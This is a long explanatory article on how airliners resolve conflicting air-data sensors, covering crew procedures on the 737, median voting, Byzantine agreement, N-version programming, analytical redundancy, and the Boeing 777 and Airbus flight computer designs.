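# Conflicting cockpit warnings: leaving pilots to resolve them, or building aircraft that resolve faults themselves

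## What happens in a cockpit when the sensors disagree?

An airliner measures its speed, its height and the angle at which its wings meet the air with small probes and vanes on the outside of the fuselage. Ice can block a probe and a bird can bend a vane, so modern airliners carry two or more of each. When their readings disagree, either the pilots or the aircraft's computers have to work out which is wrong, sometimes in the first seconds after take-off. Some aircraft are designed to show the pilots the conflicting readings, along with any alarms the bad reading has set off, and rely on the crew to find the fault. In others, software compares the readings, discards the faulty one and displays a single set of readings. Either way, a mistake can be fatal, because a wrong airspeed or a false stall warning can lead to the loss of an aircraft that is otherwise fit to fly.

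### From the probes to the displays

Engineers call these measurements, and the values computed from them, air data. A pitot probe is a forward-facing tube that catches the oncoming air and measures total pressure, which is the pressure of the surrounding atmosphere plus the extra pressure due to the aircraft's motion. A static port is a small hole flush with the fuselage skin that measures the pressure of the atmosphere alone, or nearly so. The third sensor is a hinged vane on the side of the nose that swings into line with the airflow and measures the angle of attack (AoA), the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Beyond a certain AoA the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift.

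Altitude follows from static pressure, since pressure falls with height in a known way. Airspeed follows from the difference between the two pressures. At low speeds the relation is

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{2(p_t-p_s)}{\rho_0}}$$

where $p_t$ is total pressure, $p_s$ is static pressure and $\rho_0$ is the standard density of air at sea level. (At higher speeds the formula also has to allow for the compression of the air.) An error in static pressure therefore spoils both altitude and airspeed, while a blocked pitot probe spoils only the airspeed.

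Air bends around the fuselage, so the pressure at a static port differs slightly from the true atmospheric pressure, and the difference changes with the angle of attack (AoA). A computer called the air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) corrects for this error. On the Boeing 737-800, the left and right ADIRUs each use the AoA from the vane on their own side for the correction, according to *Incidents to the Boeing 737-800 registered F-GZHO operated by Transavia France* (2020), a report by BEA, the French air accident investigators. Each pilot's main screen, the primary flight display, shows speed and altitude only from the ADIRU on that pilot's side.

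The autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight director (the guidance bars on the display that pilots steer by) also use ADIRU values. Each vane has a second electrical pickup, which sends the AoA to a stall-warning computer on the same side. If the angle gets too high, that computer starts the stick shaker, a motor that shakes the control column to warn of an approaching stall. A small set of standby instruments in the middle of the cockpit uses its own pitot probe and static ports.

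### One faulty vane

Suppose the left vane of a 737 sticks at a reading 20° too high and everything else works. The stall warning is inactive during the take-off run. Once the wheels leave the runway, the left stall-warning computer receives an AoA reading well past its threshold and starts the left stick shaker. A mechanical link joins the two control columns, so both pilots feel it. Meanwhile, the left ADIRU corrects its static pressure for the falsely high angle, so the left airspeed and altitude readings diverge from those on the right. Other computers compare the two sides and show silent amber messages on both displays when the differences exceed the thresholds BEA gives for the 737-800.

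| Message | Difference between left and right | For at least |
|---|---|---|
| IAS DISAGREE (indicated airspeed) | more than 5 knots | 5 seconds |
| ALT DISAGREE (altitude) | more than 200 feet | 5 seconds |
| AOA DISAGREE (angle of attack) | more than 10° | 10 seconds |

The crew now has a stall warning, two airspeeds, two altitudes and up to three messages, none of which identifies the faulty side. The symptoms call for different responses. Pilots respond to a stick shaker by lowering the nose. For unreliable airspeed with the flaps out, they follow the 737-800 manual by disconnecting the autopilot, autothrottle and flight directors from memory, holding the nose 10° above the horizon and setting 80% thrust. If the false airspeed reads low, it appears to confirm the false stall warning. An autopilot engaged on the left side will steer by the bad data.

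Boeing never intended pilots to solve this by looking at the AoA itself. In its account of the 737 MAX, the latest generation of the type, Boeing describes the AoA indicator as supplementary information and the AOA DISAGREE message as context for a difference in speed or altitude. It says no procedure in flight requires pilots to know the angle. Pilots do need to know which side to trust, and they can't determine that from two sources alone. Satcom Guru (2019), an aviation engineering blog, gives the general rule that two sources are enough to reveal a fault and shut a function down, but a third is needed to break the tie and keep the function running. On the 737, pilots use the standby instruments as the third source and check both displays against them.

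Two crews from the airline Transavia France did this on consecutive days in February 2018, in the same aircraft. On the first flight, a ferry trip from Norwich to Paris, the IAS DISAGREE message appeared at about lift-off. The pilots saw that the left display matched the standby airspeed and concluded that the right one was wrong. By 20,000 feet, the right display read 2,000 feet and 30 to 40 knots too low. The crew left the autopilot engaged and flew on to Paris, where a technician checked the aircraft overnight and found nothing wrong. The next morning, another crew took off with 173 passengers, saw the same messages, identified the faulty side in the same way and landed back at the airport after 40 minutes.

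Both flights ended safely, so pilots can handle sensor disagreements, but these crews did so in good conditions. The weather was clear on both days, BEA's account mentions no stick shaker, and the captain of the first flight said he might have reacted differently in cloud. Neither crew followed the procedure in order. They diagnosed the fault first and kept the automatic systems on while doing so, whereas BEA's lesson is that crews must disconnect these systems before any analysis. Crews have less room to improvise like this when a faulty sensor value also causes the aircraft to move the controls, as happened in the two fatal 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019.

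A sticky contaminant had jammed one of the two pickups inside the right vane's housing. In the flight recordings, BEA traced the abnormal readings back to March 2015, a few weeks after delivery. The right sensor's values had been moving in steps while the left sensor's moved freely. The aircraft's own data had therefore contained evidence of the fault for almost three years before it produced a message that a pilot could see. However, BEA had the benefit of hindsight and knew which sensor to look at.

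### Two ends of a range

Crew reconciliation is a design in which the pilots must work out which of several conflicting indications is true. In an integrated design, the aircraft compares its data sources, isolates the faulty one and presents one consistent state. Real aircraft fall between these two extremes. The 737-800 is close to crew reconciliation because its software detects a disagreement but leaves the pilots to work out which indication is true.

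Boeing is now moving the 737 along that range. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether each vane is behaving normally. For instance, a vane should swing briefly to a high angle as the nose comes up at take-off, and settle near zero once the aircraft has gathered speed. A vane that jumps to a very high angle and loses its heating current has probably hit a bird. If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the displays show "AOA FAIL" and which side is affected. The crew also gets a switch to silence the stick shaker, in case the monitors miss a fault. Boeing's engineers searched several million 737 flight records for AoA sensor failures and concluded that the monitors would have caught every one. That is good evidence that the monitors can catch the kinds of failure seen so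 far, but weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind, since the engineers built them around known vane behaviour.

US law makes the change compulsory. From October 2027, every newly certificated MAX must have an enhanced AoA system and a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings, and the existing fleet must have both by October 2029. The FAA, the American regulator, explained in *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) that both deadlines run from its approval of the largest model, the 737-10 or MAX 10. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that this approval came on 20 October 2026.

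The 737 long relied mostly on its crew to resolve conflicting warnings, partly because of money. Extra sensors and the software to compare them are expensive to design and certify, and a new version of an old aircraft is easier to sell if pilots can switch between the two with little retraining. The earliest 737s had only one AoA vane, according to Satcom Guru, while the BAC 1-11, a British jet of the same era, had four. Congress has also made allowances for derivative aircraft. In December 2022 it waived a deadline for modern cockpit alerting on the MAX 7 and MAX 10 and required the later retrofits instead, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*.

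There is also an engineering reason to keep the systems separate. Each of the 737's two stall-warning systems has its own sensors and shaker, so no single vane failure can silence both, but one can set off either system.

The other arguments for leaving the job to the crew concern what people and computers are good at. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, design guidelines written at NASA, Billings (1991) credited people with picking out signals in noise, reasoning under uncertainty and applying experience to problems that no designer foresaw. He described flight-critical computers as "likely to fail in unpredicted ways at unpredictable times". A maker who shares that concern will hesitate to let software discard a reading before a pilot has seen it, because the error may be in the software.

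Billings also gave reasons for letting aircraft resolve faults themselves. People cannot absorb much raw information in a short time, and he thought automation had to do tasks that were too urgent for them and hard to simplify. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Top-Level Automation*, reported similar worries from a forum held by the US pilots' union ALPA. David Woods, who studies complex systems at Ohio State University, described crews trying to keep up with a cascade of events after a sensor failure when "you don't know what to trust". An audience member complained that the industry counts on pilots to step in by hand after any malfunction, yet normally has them fly on automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing. If so, crews must resolve conflicting warnings with skills they no longer practise in ordinary flying. The designers of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, which entered service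 in 1990, followed the rule "don't tell him, do it" for failures in systems such as hydraulics and electrics where they knew what they wanted the pilot to do.

### Hard and soft limits

The best-known difference between Airbus and Boeing is who has final authority over the controls. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. Designers can add envelope protection, software that prevents or discourages the pilot from exceeding limits such as stall angle, bank or speed. *The Design Principles of Flight Deck Automation* (Brennan and Li, 2017) describes the two companies' policies. Airbus uses hard limits, which the aircraft will not exceed however hard the pilot pulls. Boeing uses soft limits, where the controls grow heavier as the aircraft nears the limit but the pilot can still exceed it by applying enough force.

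That dispute is about what the aircraft should do with a pilot's command. The choice between crew reconciliation and integrated design is a separate question about how to establish the aircraft's speed, height and angle in the first place. Airbus and Boeing disagree about limits, but both have built integrated aircraft, Airbus with the A320 and its successors and Boeing with the 777 and 787. The two questions are connected because every limit acts on measured values. If a false AoA triggers a hard limit, the pilot cannot override it with the stick alone.

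Billings preferred soft limits. He cited an incident in which the crew of an advanced wide-body had to bank abruptly to 50° to avoid a collision, and others in which pilots overstressed and damaged an aircraft but nearly always landed it. Brennan and Li found in earlier surveys that pilots tend to favour the type they fly, so pilots' opinions do little to settle the matter. Their own study took 94 Airbus and 94 Boeing incident reports from a voluntary NASA database. Among the 178 usable reports, automation problems were more common for Airbus (61 against 45) and mechanical problems for Boeing (30 against 16), and they saw no sign that either philosophy had harmed crews' performance. The sample was hand-picked from voluntary reports, with equal numbers from each maker, so it cannot yield accident or error rates. The study also did not compare ways of handling a sensor conflict.

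The makers' published philosophies don't fill that gap. Boeing states in its philosophy that the crew is responsible for the safe operation of the aircraft and that automation is there to aid pilots, not replace them. Yet Boeing's 737 and 787 handle bad data very differently. At a forum covered by Rosenkrans, Helena Reidemar, then ALPA's director of human factors, said that such documents deal with design and offer little guidance on procedures, training or the division of labour in the cockpit.

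### Human-centred automation

Billings went further than the manufacturers in working out what a pilot needs from an automated aircraft. He defined human-centred automation as automation that works cooperatively with human operators towards stated objectives. He began from the rule that the pilot in command bears final responsibility for the flight, and derived his other requirements from it. Pilots must be involved in the operation to command it, and must be informed to be involved. Because automation can fail, pilots must be able to monitor it, which is only possible if it behaves predictably. Pilots also make mistakes, so the automation should monitor them, and each must have information about the other's goals. Billings based these requirements on accident and incident reports, field studies and 35 years' work with pilots and manufacturers, and he conceded that much of his account was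 arguable.

His principles give some support to both ends of the range. He thought too much information at least as dangerous as too little, which counts against handing a crew every raw reading and alarm. But he also wanted the data behind any derived value on a display to stay visible or within reach, so that the pilot could check them. He thought automation should never fail silently, and he worried that a simple display in front of a complicated system might hide problems that emerge only in a difficult emergency. An integrated aircraft could satisfy him by showing one airspeed, naming the source it has rejected and letting the crew call up the rest of the data.

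In a later book, Billings traced the main troubles of aviation automation to its complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity. The 737 with the stuck vane has both coupling and opacity, although its pilots fly with conventional controls. One small sensor affects the stall warning, airspeed, altitude and autopilot, but nothing on the displays links these effects for a crew that does not already know about the static-pressure correction.

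## How does an aircraft decide which sensor to believe?

The Transavia crews found the faulty side of their 737 by comparing both displays with the standby instruments. Software can make that comparison many times a second, but like the pilots, it needs a third reading. If the left vane reads 4° and the right vane reads 21°, the difference does not show which one has failed. If a third vane reads 4.2° and no more than one vane has failed, the right vane must be the faulty one.

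Designers of fly-by-wire aircraft usually fit at least three sensors for each measurement that the flight controls depend on. *Soft Computing Applications in Aircraft Sensor Management and Flight Control Law Reconfiguration* (Oosterom, Babuška and Verbruggen, 2002) describes how conventional software handles the two sensors that remain after a failure. The software averages their readings. If the readings differ too much, it discards both sensors, including the healthy one, and the flight controls operate without that measurement. Designers may need a fourth sensor where losing the measurement would be catastrophic.

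### Taking the middle value

Suppose three vanes read 4.1°, 4.3° and 21.0°. Their mean is 9.8°, an angle that none of them measured. Their median is 4.3°. If the third vane swung to 90°, the mean would rise to 32.8° and the median would stay at 4.3°. With one faulty sensor out of three, the median is always either a healthy reading or a value between the two healthy readings, however wild the third becomes. Engineers call the method mid-value selection. A typical version runs through these steps several times a second or faster:

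1. Collect the readings from all sensors not yet rejected.
2. Sort them and select the middle one.
3. Compare each reading with the selected value.
4. Raise a sensor's fault count if its reading lies outside a set tolerance, and lower the count if it lies inside.
5. Reject the sensor when its count reaches a limit.

In the scheme that Oosterom and colleagues describe, the count rises by two for each reading outside tolerance and falls by one for each reading inside it. A sensor with a loose connection will therefore eventually reach the limit if more than a third of its readings are out of tolerance, even though it keeps recovering.

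*An Analysis of Redundancy Management Algorithms for Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Control Systems* (Davis, 1987) describes a NASA test system that voted on the outputs of four independent helicopter control computers every 50 milliseconds. The software rejected a signal after its average distance from the others had exceeded 4% of the signal's amplitude for 20 cycles, or one second. It readmitted the signal only after 40 consecutive cycles within tolerance. The longer wait keeps a signal near the limit from being repeatedly rejected and readmitted.

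Healthy sensors never agree exactly, because their readings contain noise and vanes on opposite sides of the nose meet different airflow when the aircraft slips sideways. A system that rejects sensors over small or brief disagreements will reject good ones in rough air, but one that tolerates large disagreements will let a slow drift continue unnoticed.

The delay does little harm if the software uses only the median, but many voting schemes blend the readings to get a smoother signal. *Fault Detection and Isolation of Aircraft Air Data/Inertial System* (Berdjag, Cieslak and Zolghadri, 2013) describes an industrial scheme that gives the median a weight of 0.5 and each of the other two readings a weight of 0.25. For the three vanes above, it would return 8.4° until the monitor rejected the bad one. Oosterom and colleagues' scheme limits how far an extreme reading may lie from the median. With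 a limit of 1°, for example, the 21.0° reading would count as 5.3° and the blend would be 4.5°.

Even then, the output jumps when the software rejects the sensor. In Oosterom and colleagues' simulations of a business jet, such jumps reached the elevator and disturbed the flight path. They fixed this by gradually reducing a suspect sensor's weight, so that it was already zero when the software rejected the sensor. Berdjag and colleagues tested a similar voter on simulated AoA sensors with false oscillations of 0.5° to 1°, and it detected the faults within 0.07 to 0.63 seconds.

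In *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026) added triple sensors to an open simulation of an airliner's cruise control system. When exactly one pair of sensors agreed within a tolerance, their voter used the average of that pair. With single sensors, moderate noise or a slow downward drift stopped the simulated aircraft from settling properly at its commanded vertical speed. When the vote's assumption held, with only one of the three sensors faulty, the aircraft met all four performance requirements. The team expected the error to pass through to the controls if two sensors were faulty.

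Small details of such rules matter. As printed, Bozzano and colleagues' formula gives no answer for readings of 4.0°, 4.8° and 5.6° with a tolerance of 1°, where the middle reading agrees with the other two but they disagree with each other. The median always gives an answer, in this case 4.8°. NASA planned to manage redundant units on the Space Shuttle similarly, by comparing the data, discarding outliers and taking the middle value, and found the job "extremely complex and troublesome".

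### The arithmetic of a vote

Let $p$ be the probability that one sensor fails during a flight, and suppose that the three sensors fail independently. A two-out-of-three vote fails if exactly two sensors fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

$$P_{\text{vote}}=3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3$$

With $p=10^{-4}$, or one failure in 10,000 flights, the result is about $3\times10^{-8}$, so three such sensors together are over 3,000 times as reliable as one.

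The calculation depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. A common-cause failure is a single event, such as ice or a design error, that disables several redundant parts together. If 5% of each sensor's failures have a common cause that disables all three, the chance of losing them all to a single event is $0.05\times10^{-4}=5\times10^{-6}$. The remaining 95% of failures are independent and add about $2.7\times10^{-8}$. Common-cause failures therefore account for almost all of the total, and the vote is 20 times as reliable as one sensor instead of 3,000 times.

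A fourth or fifth identical sensor would reduce only the already small chance that all the sensors fail independently. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, Jones (2025) estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, which would limit the gain from redundancy to a factor of ten. He recommends using parts from different makers, based on different technologies, and keeping them physically apart with separate power supplies. But probes on the same nose would still be exposed to the same ice.

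The formula also leaves out how a failed vote looks from the cockpit. Suppose two vanes freeze at 4° and the aircraft pitches up until the third correctly reads 12°. The median is 4°, so after the usual delay the monitor rejects the only working vane, leaving two frozen ones that agree perfectly. This has happened in flight. With only two vanes, one frozen and one working, the readings would at least have disagreed.

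### When one unit sends different values

A fly-by-wire aircraft has several flight control computers, and each does its own voting on the sensor readings. They must start from the same readings to reach the same answer.

A faulty unit can give different computers different readings. A weak electrical signal, for example, may register as a 1 in one receiver and a 0 in another. Suppose two healthy vanes read 4.1° and 4.3°, while a faulty third sends 2.0° to computer A and 21.0° to computer B. A's median is 4.1° and B's is 4.3°. Both are reasonable angles, but if a protection limit lies between them, one computer will act and the other will not. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, compares the units to generals who must agree on a battle plan while traitors among them send conflicting messages.

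Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that three computers cannot resolve such a conflict by comparing the values they received if one of them is faulty. Suppose the computers are A, B and C, and C is faulty. C sends the value 1 to A and the value 2 to B. When A and B exchange reports, A learns from B that C sent a 2, but A cannot tell whether C sent two different values or B misreported what it received. B has the same problem with A's report. Further exchanges do not help, because C can keep sending each computer messages that match the value it first sent there.

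Adding a fourth unit, D, solves the problem in two rounds of messages. Each unit sends its own value to the other three, then passes on the values it received. Every healthy unit then holds three reports of each other unit's value and takes the majority. If C sent 4 to A and B but 21 to D, then A, B and D all hold the reports 4, 4 and 21, and all record 4. If C sent three different values, they all find no majority and record the same default. Healthy units also record each other's values correctly, because at most one of the three reports about a healthy unit's value can be false.

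Pease and colleagues proved that reaching agreement despite $f$ faulty units requires at least $3f+1$ units in total. Their method takes $f+1$ rounds of messages. According to a later note on their paper, engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

The requirement falls if units sign their messages with a code that other units can check but not forge. A faulty unit can then withhold a message but cannot alter one undetected. The healthy units can agree on what was sent however many others are faulty, though a majority vote on the agreed values still needs a healthy majority, which takes $2f+1$ units. Most aircraft faults are accidental rather than malicious, so the code need not be cryptographically strong. Pease and colleagues thought any code that scrambled the data suitably would be enough against random errors.

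The procedure ensures that the computers hold identical sets of readings, but not that those readings are accurate. The computers still need mid-value selection to choose from the set, and three frozen probes would give every computer the same wrong answer.

### Programs that fail together

The voting software can also be a common cause of failure. Three computers running the same program will make the same mistake when they receive the same input. One answer is N-version programming, in which separate teams write $N$ programs from one specification and a voter compares the outputs. Its proponents expected the programs to fail more or less independently, in which case the arithmetic above would also apply to software.

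Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked alone from the same specification and did not discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million test cases and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

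Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

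The programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases when precision is limited. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

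Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had championed N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. In their own study, six teams working in six programming languages produced 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

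Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that published failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults was the wrong test, since different faults can cause two programs to fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not measured whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's, had measured this and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

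The reply is more convincing than the criticism, at least on independence. The critics' point about students is harder to dismiss, though it also applies to the UCLA studies. Knight and Leveson noted that one participant with over ten years' professional experience had made errors that caused failures coinciding with those of a student with none.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding tools instead of students. It used five tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, and 48 passed the acceptance test.

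| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases with two or more failures | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Mean failures per million, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Mean failures per million, vote of three | about 40 | 131 |

Voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17 in the first experiment and 3 in the second. If the programs had failed independently at the students' average rate, the factor would have been over 400. In the 2026 experiment, 68% of all possible trios never failed. The rest failed on about 416 cases each, close to the maximum of 419 for any trio. Voting therefore removed isolated mistakes but had almost no effect on one that many programs shared. Those programs calculated the circle passing through three points, when the specification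 required the smallest circle enclosing them. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several tools.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their problem, not that dissimilar software was useless. Dissimilar software can also be used just to detect faults, which is a more modest purpose than voting. Two different programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if they disagreed.

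The result does rule out multiplying the programs' failure rates together to claim extreme reliability. For a critical airliner system, regulators look for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, longer than any feasible test. Butler and Finelli concluded in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments also cannot establish that programs fail independently at such low rates.

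### Calculating one measurement from others

If similar sensors can fail together, it makes sense to check them against something that works differently. Analytical redundancy means checking or replacing a sensor with a value calculated from other kinds of measurement. The physics of lift provides a simple example. In steady, level flight the wing's lift equals the aircraft's weight $W$:

$$W=\tfrac12\rho V^2S\,(C_0+C_\alpha\alpha)$$

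Here $\rho$ is air density, $V$ is airspeed, $S$ is wing area and $\alpha$ is the AoA. The bracket is the lift coefficient, which rises roughly in a straight line with angle until the wing nears the stall. $C_0$ and $C_\alpha$ are constants for a given flap setting. Rearranging gives either quantity from the other:

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{C_\alpha}\left(\frac{2W}{\rho V^2S}-C_0\right),\qquad V=\sqrt{\frac{2W}{\rho S\,(C_0+C_\alpha\alpha)}}$$

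Take an airliner of 67 tonnes with a wing area of 125 m², flying at 250 knots near sea level, with illustrative constants of $C_0=0.1$ and $C_\alpha=0.1$ per degree. The first formula gives an AoA of 4.2°. If one vane reads 4.3° and another 21°, the calculation breaks the tie without a third vane. At 250 knots, the straight-line formula would turn an angle of 21° into lift of more than four times the aircraft's weight, and the accelerometers would show it. (A real wing would probably have stalled first.)

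Oosterom and colleagues used a calculated value as a "virtual sensor", which could be used to decide between two real sensors or to check the last one left. Boeing is adding monitors to the 737 MAX that use the same idea to check that a vane moves as expected during take-off. Military Aerospace's *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* describes calculated values as extra evidence that does not remove the need for physical sensors.

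If the angle-of-attack (AoA) vane reads 1° too high, the airspeed calculated from the lift equation in this example is about 21 knots too low. Entering a weight 5% too high adds about 6 knots to the calculated airspeed. Ice on the wing changes the equation's constants, and turns and gusts break the assumption that lift equals weight, although accelerometers can correct for much of that. Most importantly, the equation links airspeed and AoA, so if ice has blocked the pitot probes, the AoA calculated from their airspeed reading will also be wrong.

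Inertial sensors avoid that last problem because they sit inside the aircraft and do not depend on the airflow. In still air with the wings level, the AoA is the pitch angle minus the angle of climb, so an aircraft pitched up 6° and climbing at 2° has an AoA of 4°. *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (2016) develops a much fuller version that uses ground speed, pitch, acceleration and altitude to find faults in AoA and airspeed sensors. A companion paper, *Implementation of real-time moving horizon estimation for robust air data sensor fault* (2016), applies the method to simulated cases in which two of three sensors fail at once, which would defeat an ordinary vote.

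Wind is the main difficulty, because inertial sensors measure motion relative to the ground, while a wing responds to motion relative to the air. At 250 knots, an unmeasured updraught of 5 metres per second shifts the AoA by about 2°. A sudden change of wind can also look much like an airspeed sensor fault in the data. According to the 2016 work, a detector designed to ignore wind completely would ignore airspeed faults too, so designers have to accept either some false alarms or some missed faults.

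### Estimators trained on data

A neural network can learn the relation between sensors from recorded examples, without anyone writing down the physics. In *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements*, Smith, Swift and colleagues (2026) stuck vibration sensors to the inside of a vehicle's skin and trained a network to infer speed and angle of attack from the shaking that turbulent air causes. Nothing protrudes into the airflow, so there is no tube to block or vane to bend. The mean errors were less than 2.27 metres per second for speed and 0.44° for angle of attack.

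Those errors would be small enough to expose a vane that was 17° out, but the test was easy. Smith and colleagues trained the network on parts of 16 wind-tunnel runs and tested it on other parts of the same runs, so it was never tested on a new flight condition or on an iced or damaged skin. Their speed error was 0.21%, which implies an airspeed of about 1,080 metres per second, over four times an airliner's cruising speed. The result shows that vibration carries the necessary information, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on an airliner.

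*A Narwhal-Inspired Sensing-to-Control Framework for Small Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (2025) trains a network to estimate airspeed, AoA and sideslip from probe pressures. The wind-tunnel tests were at low speeds, 8 to 12 metres per second, with angles of up to 10° either way and artificial gusts. A blocked probe could still corrupt the network's estimates.

*Airspeed estimation for UAVs using only propeller feedback* (2025) infers a drone's airspeed without a probe, from the behaviour of its propeller, which a jet airliner lacks. It also describes an earlier network that estimated airspeed from inertial data, elevator movements and measured airflow angles. Those inputs would suit a jet better, but a faulty airflow-angle vane would distort the airspeed estimate, much as it does on the 737.

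Other researchers still prefer equations, partly because they can prove how the equations will behave. *Pitot-Aided Attitude and Air Velocity Estimation with Almost Global Asymptotic Stability Guarantees* (2026) combines a pitot probe with other onboard sensors and tests the method on real flight data. If the model's assumptions hold, the estimate is guaranteed to converge on the true value from almost any starting error. The model assumes that the pitot probe works, so the method cannot compensate for a blocked one.

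## How are aircraft built to resolve faults themselves?

The Boeing 777 and the fly-by-wire Airbus family that began with the A320 in 1988 both carry several flight control computers. On the 777, every computer calculates every command, and the aircraft acts on the middle result. On an Airbus, one computer controls a given surface and others stand by to take over. Each Airbus computer contains a second one that checks its calculations.

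### The 777: nine lanes and a vote

*Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes how a pilot's command reaches the control surfaces. Sensors on the control column, wheel and pedals send electrical signals to four units called actuator control electronics (ACEs). The ACEs digitize the signals and send them over three data buses, which are links shared by many units. Three primary flight computers combine these values with air data and calculate how far each control surface should move. The ACEs then convert the results into signals for the hydraulic actuators.

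In *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*, the Boeing engineer Y. C. Yeh (1998) described the design's central feature as triple redundancy in all the hardware, including the computers, the electrical and hydraulic power and the communication paths. Each of the three flight computers is divided into three "lanes", each with its own processor, power supply and connection to the buses, for nine lanes in all.

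The lanes in a computer use different processors. The patent *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in a multi-channel system* (Yeh, 1996) gives the example of one chip each from AMD, Motorola and Intel. A design error in one type of chip therefore affects only one lane in each computer, and the other two outvote it. The lanes also use different compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Neither precaution protects against a mistake in the specification, which all nine lanes would reproduce.

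Only one lane in each computer, the command lane, sends commands to the rest of the aircraft. The other two lanes make the same calculations and check the command lane. Each computer receives data from all three buses but transmits on only one, so a fault in a lane is unlikely to disrupt more than one bus.

Boeing put the three computers on separate clocks because a fault in a shared timing system might spread to all three. The drawback is that even healthy computers produce slightly different commands at any moment. Two or three actuators drive each main control surface, and if each obeyed a different computer, they would strain against one another, which engineers call a force fight.

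*Method and apparatus for implementing a databus voter to select flight command signals* (Jackson, 1996) describes Boeing's solution, a voter in each computer. Suppose the left computer calculates an aileron angle of 5.0°, the centre computer 5.2° and a faulty right computer 12.0°. Each computer puts its result on its own bus and receives the other two results. Each voter then selects the middle value, 5.2°, and sends it to the actuators that its computer controls. All the actuators receive nearly the same command, and none receives 12.0°.

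Jackson also covers the case where a computer's command is missing or out of date.

| Valid commands available to a voter | Command it sends |
|---|---|
| Its own and both others | The middle of the three |
| Its own and one other | The middle of those two and the last voted command |
| Its own only | Its own |

The last voted command works as a tie-breaker. If the right computer went silent, the left calculated 5.0°, the centre wrongly calculated 12.0° and the last vote was 5.1°, the left voter would choose the middle value, 5.1°.

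As with sensors, taking the middle value immediately blocks a large false command, which gives the monitors time to distinguish a broken computer from a brief difference in timing. The voter works independently of the lane's main processor and is simple enough for engineers to test completely. The computer's other two lanes check that each selected value follows the rule, and if one does not, the computer switches to another lane.

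The flight computers also monitor every other unit that sends messages on the buses. In Yeh's scheme, the three lanes of each computer vote on whether a unit is faulty, then the three computers vote on the result. The computers reject a unit only if the majority against it persists. Yeh's target was less than one failure in ten billion flight hours, counting both loss of function and active malfunction. That is a design requirement, not a measured rate, and Butler and Finelli's argument about testing applies fully to it.

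Airlines can use some of the redundancy to avoid cancelling flights. According to Bartley, a 777 may carry passengers for ten days with two of its nine lanes failed, if they are in different computers, and for one day with an entire flight computer failed.

### Airbus: pairs that switch themselves off

An Airbus flight control computer is in effect two computers side by side, which Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris call the command channel and the monitoring channel in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*. Each has its own processor, memory, power supply and software. The command channel calculates the order for a control surface and the monitoring channel checks it. If their results differ significantly, the channel that detects the difference opens relays that disconnect the computer from the rest of the aircraft.

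The pair doesn't need to know which half is wrong, because another computer is ready to take over. On the A340-600, four computers can control pitch, two primary (PRIM) and two secondary (SEC), and any one of them is sufficient. The handover works like this:

1. PRIM1 normally moves both elevators, using the green hydraulic system, and adjusts the tailplane with its first electric motor.
2. If PRIM1 or one of its actuators fails, PRIM2 takes over. It uses the blue hydraulic system for the left elevator, the yellow one for the right and the tailplane's second motor.
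3. If PRIM2 also fails, control passes to SEC1, and then from one secondary computer to the other.

The standby computers stay powered so that hidden faults show up before the computers are needed. Traverse and colleagues say that three computers would meet the safety target, and that Airbus added the fourth so that an aircraft could depart with one already broken.

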